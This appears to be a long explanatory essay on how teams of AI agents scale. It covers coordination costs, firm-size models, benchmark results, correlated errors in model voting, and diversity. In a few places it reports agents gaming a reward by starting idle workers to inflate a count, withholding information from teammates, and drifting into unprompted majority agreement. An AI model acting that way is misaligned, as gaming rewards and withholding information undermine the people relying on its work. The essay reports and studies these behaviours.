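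Economists usually explain why firms exist by "transaction costs", arguing that people form a company when giving instructions inside it is cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task. The same comparison applies to AI agents. A coordinator that can start copies with known abilities has little reason to hold an auction for a task, but it will generally have to buy any data it needs from another company. Large AI organisations will probably use coordinators internally and markets to deal with outsiders, much as companies do now.

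Fast markets can also fail quickly. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices. One proposed defence is to give agents their own currency and limit how easily it converts into ordinary money, so that a crash among agents does less harm to the human economy. But a market completely sealed off from that economy would be useless to it. The paper also cites early evidence that more capable AI negotiators get better deals, which would favour whoever could afford the best model.

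### Training models to coordinate

Early agent teams relied on prompts that told each member how to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would soon train models for teamwork instead. In 2026, Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach a coordinator in its Kimi K2.5 model when to start other agents and what to give them. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 agents over 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps. These figures are maximums and do not show that 300 agents do better work than 100.

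Moonshot trained the coordinator and left the workers unchanged. If both changed at once, it would be hard to tell whether a failure came from the coordinator's plan or the workers' execution. The company found that a coordinator tends to end up doing everything itself, which it calls "serial collapse". Rewarding the coordinator for starting more agents helps, but it can then earn the reward by starting agents that do nothing useful.

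Moonshot's answer is to count "critical steps". For each stage of the work, the count adds the coordinator's own steps to those of whichever worker took the most:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (coordinator's steps + longest worker's steps).

Ten workers that share 100 steps equally add only 10 to the count, but they add 91 if one worker takes 91 steps and the others take one each. A coordinator that has to keep the count low therefore learns to divide work evenly, and gains nothing by starting idle agents.

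Training every member of a team together is harder, because the group can settle into working separately. At first an agent's messages contain little of value, so its teammates do better by ignoring them. Once they ignore messages, no agent gains anything by learning to write good ones. Each agent can keep improving at its own work without the group ever learning that cooperation would achieve more. Rewarding the whole group for success does not necessarily solve this problem, although it stopped agents from withholding numbers in an experiment described earlier.

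Small experiments in training agents to communicate are now cheap. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, kashif, mhassanch and colleagues (2026) published an example that takes about five hours on two processors and costs roughly $50, though they warn that multi-agent systems are hard to get working.

The largest teams may need less instruction than these difficulties suggest. Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) is an interview with the OpenAI researcher, who, like Ord, sees a team as a way to save time with some loss of efficiency. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, 许's Chinese summary of the interview, adds that agents can divide up work, review one another's results and form hierarchies by themselves. They might have learned this through training for teamwork, or from the large amount people have written about running organisations.

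## Coordination costs and the size an organisation can reach

An operator can start a thousand agents almost as easily as ten, but each agent may get less done in the larger group. Coordination costs are the extra time, tokens and errors that come from working together. Human organisations have them too, which helps explain why no single company has grown to employ everyone.

### Why companies stop growing

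In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets can organise production, and why one company does not produce everything. He argued that companies exist because they reduce transaction costs, since giving instructions is often cheaper than negotiating contracts. But giving instructions becomes more expensive as a company grows, because managers with more to run make worse decisions. A company therefore expands until organising one more activity internally would cost as much as buying the result from someone else. For example, a carmaker might save money by making its own seats but lose money by growing its own rubber.

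Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described one of these internal costs in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A group of n people contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, and each pair may need to communicate. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 people form 4,950, and 10,000 people form about 50 million. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, since the existing staff must stop to train the newcomers and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

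Suppose each member of a team works 40 hours a week and spends 15 minutes of it talking to each of the others. The team then has

n × (40 − 0.25 × (n − 1))

hours left for other work. This total rises until the team has about 80 members, who each spend half the week talking. Adding more people reduces it, and a team of 161 would do nothing but talk.

Large organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. In a strict hierarchy of 10,000 people, only 9,999 pairs need to communicate, because each person except the one at the top reports to one manager. But information then has to pass through several managers, who have limited attention and may leave out something important.

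Incentives also weaken as a group grows. If two partners share profits equally, one who earns the business an extra $100 keeps $50. With 100 partners, that person keeps only $1, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. In psychology, the Ringelmann effect is the decline in each person's contribution as a group grows. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to apply the idea to teams of AI agents.

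### Which limits apply to agents

Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one model may avoid several of these problems because they can share their full context, can pursue a common objective, and have no careers to protect.

Limited attention is harder to avoid. Brooks's formula applies to agents as well as people, and every message takes up part of the recipient's context window. Epoch AI points out that long contexts containing nearly identical pieces of code can confuse current models. This is one reason to divide work among several agents, but the agents then have to tell one another what they have found.

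Liu uses the term "contextual transaction cost", by analogy with Coase, for the cost of making what one agent knows usable by another. It includes tokens, delay, details lost in summaries, gradual changes of meaning, and the effort of checking. On this account, adding an agent improves a group only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, different ideas and better checking exceed the extra costs of sharing context, computing and managing risk. In Coase's theory, companies weigh up a new activity in much the same way.

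### Competence, coordination and the best size

Imas and colleagues turn these ideas into a model of how large a firm should be. A firm has m workers, who may be people or AI agents. Its competence, L, depends on how good they are at the tasks themselves. Its coordination, y, is their average ability to work with others. In the paper's main example, each worker produces

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1),

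where φ (the Greek letter phi) determines how much the firm gains from dividing up the work.

The middle factor represents that gain. With φ = 1.75, the value in the example, it rises quickly as the first workers join and then levels off at about 5.8. The last factor combines two opposing effects. Workers build on what their colleagues do, which multiplies each worker's output by (1+m)^y, but they also divide their attention among those colleagues, which divides each worker's output by 1+m. If y is less than 1, the loss of attention is the larger effect, and that loss grows as the firm does.

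The best size, in this model, is the one that gives the highest output per worker. To find it, take the logarithm of the formula and set its rate of change with respect to m to zero:

φ/(1+m)² − (1−y)/(1+m) = 0.

The first term is the benefit of dividing the work a little further, and the second is the cost of coordinating a slightly larger firm. Multiplying both by (1+m)² gives φ = (1−y)(1+m), so the best size is

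m* = φ/(1−y) − 1.

The best size does not depend on L, so making every worker twice as competent doubles the firm's output without changing how large it should be. Better coordination, however, makes a larger firm worthwhile. The table shows the results for φ = 1.75 and L = 1.

| Coordination, y | Best size | Output per worker at the best size | Output per worker in a firm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
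| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | about 17 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 1.01 | no limit | keeps rising | 6.3 |

When y is 0.75, a worker in a firm of 10,000 produces only about a fifth as much as one in a firm of six. When y is 0.99, the best size is 174, but a firm of 10,000 produces only 3% less per worker than a firm of that size. A collective could therefore grow very large while losing little output per worker, even if y were slightly below 1.

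Doubling the workforce of a large firm multiplies its total output by about 2^y, or 1.7 when y is 0.75, so output per worker falls. If there are many small jobs to do, the same people would produce more in separate firms of six, so the size with the greatest total output is not the best one. But someone with a single enormous project might accept lower output per worker to get more done in total.

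In a large firm, y therefore has much the same role as λ, the exponent that describes how research output grows with the number of researchers. If Ord's estimates of λ for AI swarms also applied to y, the best group would have between two and five agents. That calculation is only an illustration, because Imas and colleagues chose φ for convenience.

### Human teams against a more capable AI

The same model shows how people could outperform an AI that is more competent than any of them. Workers in the example need two skills, coding and writing. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers have the reverse. If s₁ and s₂ are the firm's average skills at the two tasks, its competence is

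L = 2 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂).

This type of average, the harmonic mean, is low whenever either skill is low. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each has an average skill of 5 at both tasks, so its competence is also 5.

An AI with a skill of 4 at both tasks would have a competence of 4, more than twice that of any person in the example but still below the team's. Running more copies would not raise it, because they would all have the same strengths and weaknesses. Imas and colleagues call the human team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". A mixed firm of six people with a coordination of 0.75 produces 13.8 units per worker, compared with 5.0 for a firm of six coders.

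Some people in the example are bad at coding and writing, with a skill of 1 at each, but good at helping others work together, with a coordination of 0.97. Adding one of these coordinators to a mixed firm of six raises its total output from about 83 to 91, although the coordinator would rank last in any test of individual work. Testing agents one at a time could miss a similar talent in an AI model.

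The human advantage depends on the model including only one type of AI. A developer that could train one version to code and another to write could combine specialists as a human organisation does, and could also copy them. People would keep the advantage only if their skills differed in ways that developers could not reproduce.

### What happens above y = 1

For y to exceed 1, each new member must add more to the others' work than it takes from their attention. Shared discoveries could have this effect. Suppose every agent in a group invents a different tool that saves all of them 0.1% of their time. With 100 agents, the tools make each one about 11% more productive, and with 1,000, about 2.7 times as productive. The gain would shrink if agents invented the same tools or had to spend much time learning to use them.

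Imas and colleagues call AI with coordination above 1 "supercooperative". If AI becomes more competent but its coordination stays at about the human average, the best AI firm in their example still has about seven copies. If coordination passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. In a large enough market, almost all production then moves to one giant AI firm, but in a small market the firm runs out of customers first. This concentration can happen even if the AI is only moderately good at individual tasks.

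Imas and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is somewhat ad hoc and stress that the scenarios are not forecasts. A best size of six or seven does not describe real companies, some of which employ more than a million people. Companies reach that size partly through layers of management and standard procedures, and the model leaves out how these work. The threshold at y = 1 is more general than the example's numbers because it does not depend on φ. Even so, Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent one firm from growing without limit.

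The model also measures output as a quantity of goods, so it cannot predict whether a larger firm would solve harder problems. A million useful small programs might count for more than one major discovery by this measure. The model treats competence and coordination as separate abilities, although an AI system that understands a task better may also explain it better to a colleague.

### An early claim about a thousand agents

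Nobody has measured y directly for AI agents. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, points out that most widely used tests were designed for single agents and cannot measure how well agents coordinate, how much overhead communication adds, or how agents recover from failures. Researchers have usually compared the results of teams of different sizes or structures instead.

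In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) made an early claim that bigger teams do better. They arranged agents running on GPT-3.5 in networks called MacNet. An agent at each point in the network produced a piece of work, and an agent on each link criticised it and asked for improvements. The largest network had 64 points. With every pair linked, it also had 2,016 critics, for a total of 2,080 agents.

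MacNet passed only the latest version of the work along the network, so the last agent's context grew in proportion to the number of nodes. Passing on every conversation would have made it grow roughly with the square of that number. The slower growth made large networks practical, but agents could lose track of distant contributions and sometimes returned to an earlier version.

As Qian and colleagues added agents, quality rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off at around a hundred agents in most networks, a pattern they called a "collaborative scaling law". Irregular networks did better on average than those in which every pair of agents was linked, and took about half the time. Too many links may have overwhelmed the agents with information.

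The evidence for a general law is weak. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, a single agent solved 61%, while the six types of network solved between 37% and 55%. Larger networks also wrote much longer answers, and some of the scoring methods tended to give longer answers higher scores. If most of the benefit is reached by a hundred agents, the experiment provides little reason to expect more from a thousand.

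### Teams and single agents on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a more careful comparison and is the source of the figures that Huxiu reported. It tested nine models: three versions of GPT-5, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Agents in the "independent" teams never communicated. The other teams had a coordinator, debated as peers, or did both. One Claude model was no longer available for two of the tests, which left 260 combinations of model, team and task.

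The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the percentage by which the best and worst kinds of team differed from it.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
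| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes, so the 81% gain in finance means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was close to zero.

The finance tasks were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news about a company while others examined its official filings and the effects on its operations, and a coordinator then combined the results. A single agent researched these topics one after another and did not get far enough with any of them.

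Making an object in Minecraft, a building game, takes a few steps, each depending on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team of agents given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. The inventory was already visible to everyone and looking up the recipe took no time, so the team spent much of its budget discussing a task that one agent could finish in three turns.

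In the web-search test where Kim and colleagues compared them, teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers also did worse than teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers. In the Imas example, by contrast, coordinators raised a firm's output despite having little skill of their own. A coordinator may have less influence when the workers are not good enough to carry out its plan.

### What "17.2 times" means

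Imas and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that uncoordinated agents amplify errors by up to 17.2 times. The figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that the agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The figure for teams with a coordinator was 4.4.

Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Kim and colleagues also found that the larger measure did not significantly predict a team's performance after they controlled for the team's other features.

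The independent teams also had no method for choosing the best answer. Software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well repeated attempts at a problem work when a verifier can pick out the correct answer.

### Small budgets and strong single agents

Kim and colleagues gave each attempt an average of only 4,800 tokens, whether one agent or a team made it. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team that combined a coordinator with discussion among peers took 44. For teams of n agents, the approximate number of turns was

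2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Doubling a large team would more than triple the number of turns. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, leaving about 30 tokens, or roughly one sentence, for each turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. In their tests of teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five under a coordinator.

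This limit is partly due to the very small token budget. An organisation with millions of tokens would not have to choose between reasoning and communication so soon. But if the number of turns kept growing faster than the number of agents, communication would eventually take up too much of any budget.

The study's most reliable finding is that extra agents seldom help once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%, the threshold that Huxiu reported. On the software and command-line tests, this rule correctly predicted in 94% of cases whether a team would help. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version published by *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes it as a practical rule for choosing a system rather than a universal principle.

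Better models would gradually make teams unnecessary if the rule held everywhere. Xin Liu, one of the researchers, concluded more narrowly in VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* that better models raise the standard a team has to beat, but several agents can still help with tasks that divide naturally. People also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again succeed less than 45% of the time.

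### Why teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agents at work to find the causes of failure. The records came from seven open-source systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Most of the agents ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, though some used open models such as Qwen2.5.

The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups. The first group came from the system's design, such as badly specified roles. The second arose between agents, for example when they misunderstood one another or pursued conflicting objectives. The third involved checking, as when a team accepted a faulty result or stopped before testing it. One change to a system's workflow raised its success rate by 9.4%.

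The failure rates do not measure the cost of coordination, because a single agent would also have failed at many of the tasks. The records are more useful for showing what goes wrong. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models alone will not prevent all these failures, since even organisations of capable people can fail if they are badly structured.

### Tests on models from 2026

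Anthropic tested that prediction on newer models in August 2026. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and the group shared a discussion forum and a code repository. To add work to the game, an agent submitted a "pull request", a proposed change that the group could merge into the main version.

Larger groups merged a smaller proportion of the changes they proposed. This proportion fell steeply for the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents running on these models proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

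Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents often worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, had little effect with any model.

These results fit poorly with Cemri and colleagues' emphasis on organisational design, since changing the model mattered much more than changing the instructions about roles. They also suggest that competence and coordination may improve together, contrary to the simplest version of the Imas model. Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to reduce the number of pairs that need to communicate, and human programmers do it too. It works less well when a change in one part of a program requires changes in many others.

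However, merging code does not ensure a good product. All the groups produced bad games, with confusing controls and a pace too fast for human players. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination might not have corrected.

Anthropic also tested cooperation on a task that divides more easily, searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. A group of 45 agents running on Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, which Anthropic had assigned to particular parts of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

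The cooperating agents found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of those flaws were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the main parts of the code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so using both found more than either did alone. The cooperating agents also built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, which could help more in longer projects.

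Neither experiment provides an estimate of y. The game experiment varied group size but had no good measure of useful output, while the search for flaws had a clear measure but only one group size. Estimating y would require giving groups of different sizes the same kind of divisible work and the same budget per agent, then measuring how total output grows with group size.

Imas and colleagues report a rough estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that less than 10% of recent breakthroughs came from coordination among agents, and the rest from the ability of individual agents to work on a problem for a long time. If he is right, most of the recent improvement would be in the model's L term, which makes every agent more productive without increasing the best group size.

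## Shared mistakes, differing views and the checking of results

Coordinating a large group may be worth the effort if the group makes fewer mistakes than its members do individually. Members can correct one another by pooling their judgements, for example in a vote, or check each answer against something outside the group, such as an experiment. Pooling works well only when members make different mistakes, but copies of one AI model tend to make the same ones.

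### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, face a question with two possible answers. Each judge is right with probability p, and one judge's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

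where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k judges from n. Each term gives the chance that exactly k judges are right.

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The figure approaches 100% as more judges are added. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

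The theorem predicts near-perfect answers from a large group of judges only if they err independently. An operator can turn one AI judge into 101 for the cost of the compute, but if the model learned a false claim about a drug in training, every copy will probably repeat it and they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

Statisticians who design surveys have a formula for this problem. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average of n judges' errors has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent judges' errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

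m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, a thousand judges provide about as much information as five independent ones. A million would provide about the same amount, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority only about 68% of the time. That figure is a rough guide to the accuracy of the thousand correlated judges, which depends on more than their average correlation. Reducing ρ to 0.1 would double the limit to ten.

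### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random.

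Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An operator who fills a panel with the best available models may therefore be choosing those whose mistakes overlap most.

Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) allows a rough comparison with humans. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If those correlations held in larger groups, any number of such models would be worth at most 1.3 independent forecasters, and a human crowd could be worth between three and ten.

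Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to a panel of nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for the majority in a simulation where the same models erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

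Kohli also tried giving more weight to the better judges, but this closed at most 11% of the gap. The test may overstate the problem for questions with firm answers, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

### Right answers that a vote discards

A group can vote for a wrong answer even when one of its members has the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which at least one was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

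Multiple-choice tests inflate this kind of figure, so the 98.4% does not prove that the group almost always knew the answer. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. Open questions measure the group's knowledge better because a lucky guess is much less likely.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β, the rate at which every model in a group is wrong on the same question. If a group's final answer is always one of its members' answers, the group's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. This limit applies to votes, debates that end with one member's answer, and routers, which send each question to the model that seems most suitable. It does not apply when agents combine partial results into an answer that none of them had.

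Chen gave 67 models a set of open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, so β, the share of problems on which all the models fail, was 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but Chen also proved that correlations between pairs cannot determine β.

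A small example shows why. In each of two groups, three models, A, B and C, answer four questions. The table lists which models get each question wrong.

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model misses two questions and each pair of models misses exactly one question together, so the correlations are identical. In the first group, at least one model answers each question correctly, but if the models that err choose the same wrong answer, a majority vote is right only on question 1. In the second group, every model misses question 1, but a majority vote is right on the other three. Someone who could recognise a right answer would score four out of four with the first group and three out of four with the second.

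Choosing the right model for a question in advance is difficult. On a mix of fairly easy tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, while at least one model was right on 96.7% of questions. Chen tried four routers, which choose a model for each question, and the most successful recovered only 9% of the difference between those two scores. One router was a language model that read a summary of every model's strengths and then sent all the questions to the best model.

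### Hong and Page's diverse problem solvers

Differences within a group can help with problem solving as well as voting. When members build on one another's partial solutions, someone with a different method may be able to continue where the rest are stuck. Hong and Page (2004) formalised this idea with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

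Their simulation has 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value, and the aim is to find the highest value. Each problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as (3, 7, 12). That solver checks 3 points ahead, then 7, then 12, moving whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps reaches one. There are 6,840 such lists. In a group, each solver starts from the best point the previous one found. Ten solvers picked at random did better together than the ten that had done best alone. The best solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

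The theorem extends this to a general claim that a large enough random group will outperform a group of the best individuals. Page later summarised it as "diversity trumps ability".

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. They assume that every solver sometimes fails alone, that some solver in the pool can always improve on the result when the search is stuck, and that several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so it always succeeds. If the pool is much larger than that group, its best members will all be copies of the single best solver, so together they still sometimes fail.

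The simulation does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it has to be judged separately. Thompson repeated it and got the same result, but she also found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show when.

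Thompson objects that the theorem cannot guide hiring, because no employer can clone the best applicant fifty times. The operator of an AI collective can copy the best agent fifty times, and so has a real choice between those copies and a mixed group. Thompson adds that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. Copies of a language model are more flexible, because their output has some randomness and a coordinator can give each copy a different part of the task. The assumption that extra copies add nothing is therefore too strong for AI agents, although it describes them better than it describes people.

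*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups have an advantage in variety when a problem has many misleading local peaks and many possible ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that, in studies of groups, diversity matters more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical and mathematical problems. Copying the best agent may therefore do little harm in mathematics but much more in forecasting.

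### Similar ideas

Models can give similar answers even to creative requests, which might be expected to bring out more variety than multiple-choice tests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. They also measured how similar answers to 100 open-ended requests were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some models produced the same sentence word for word.

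Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison is unfair. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score highly for similarity even if their ideas differ. They found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. In a new test covering 12 topics and 15 later models, answers about time were also among the least varied.

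The criticism weakens the evidence but does not overturn it. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, and 80.5% of the newer models' answers about time still mentioned a river. Neither group collected answers from people, who may also mention rivers often. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so an operator may be able to get more ideas out of the same models this way.

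### Agreement that nobody asked for

Agents that start with different views may lose those differences once they can see what others think. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, August 2026) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options at random. One at a time, the agents then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward, and no instruction to agree.

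Most models tended to follow the majority, and a single equation described nearly all of them. If m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, the chance that an agent chooses the first is

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Here β has a different meaning from the one in Chen's work. It is the "majority force", the strength of an agent's pull towards the popular choice. Physicists use the same equation to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

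In a group split 60 to 40, m = 0.2. If the pull towards the majority is β = 0.5, the next agent picks the popular option 55% of the time, less than its current 60% support, so the majority shrinks. With β = 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time and the majority grows. The tipping point is β = 1, but complete agreement requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

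In most of the models tested, the pull towards agreement weakened as groups grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate in groups of 1,000, the largest they tried. They compare these figures with the limit of roughly 200 people that some anthropologists propose for informal human groups.

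The comparison with people is weak, because human groups hold together through relationships and institutions, whereas these agents saw only a list of choices. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. The experiment had no correct answer, so it could not test whether agents would follow a wrong majority. If they did, a few early mistakes could spread to the whole group, and the final vote would contain little more information than those first opinions.

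Agents can also fail to agree when agreement is the task. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a common number when no agent preferred one number to another. The groups did not agree reliably even when every agent was honest, and larger groups did worse. Most failures came from discussions that stalled or ran out of time. The rules were more demanding than a choice between two visible options, which may explain why the two experiments suggest opposite conclusions.

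A coordinator can avoid both problems by collecting every agent's answer before sharing any of them. This preserves whatever independence the agents have from their training but cannot add to it.

### The case for many different models

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI developers should build communities of different models instead of one very capable model. They expect such a community to explore more possible solutions and to pursue unpopular hypotheses for longer. It could also give cautious and speculative work to different members, since few researchers are good at both.

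The history of stomach ulcers illustrates their point about unpopular hypotheses. For decades, doctors debated whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954, one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few people carried on, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published the evidence that eventually proved the bacterial explanation right. If every researcher had responded to the 1954 study in the same way, by giving up on bacteria, nobody would have been looking for that evidence.

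Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that one model can provide this variety by criticising its own work. If its training left out a fact about chemistry, the model will lack that fact both when it writes and when it criticises. They suggest making agents differ through randomness in their output, prompts that assign different perspectives, and different training data or designs, which they consider the deepest kind of difference.

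The argument relies partly on Hong and Page's theorem, so it shares the weaknesses that Thompson identified in the theorem. It also assumes that differently built models will make different mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies share many errors. That finding does not refute the proposal, because today's leading models have similar designs and learn from similar data. The proposed community would need models that differ more than these do, and someone would have to pay to train them. Singer and Garzino Demo also describe the costs of running such a community as "often negligible", which is hard to reconcile with the coordination costs that other researchers have measured.

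### Creative teams and an unread noticeboard

The best result for AI teams comes from a direct comparison with human teams. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 341 ideas from 114 human teams and 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents. Each team had three or six members. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving, and coping with an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". A language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from.

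Hu and colleagues multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.50 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. The advantage came from novelty, since the two kinds of team scored almost the same for usefulness.

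Most of that advantage came from the individual agents rather than from teamwork. Single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, already far above the human teams. The best team arrangement for each model scored between 0.298 and 0.345. By that measure, a single agent accounted for roughly 70–80% of the lead over people. Teamwork's share may be overstated, because the researchers compared single agents with only the best arrangement for each model.

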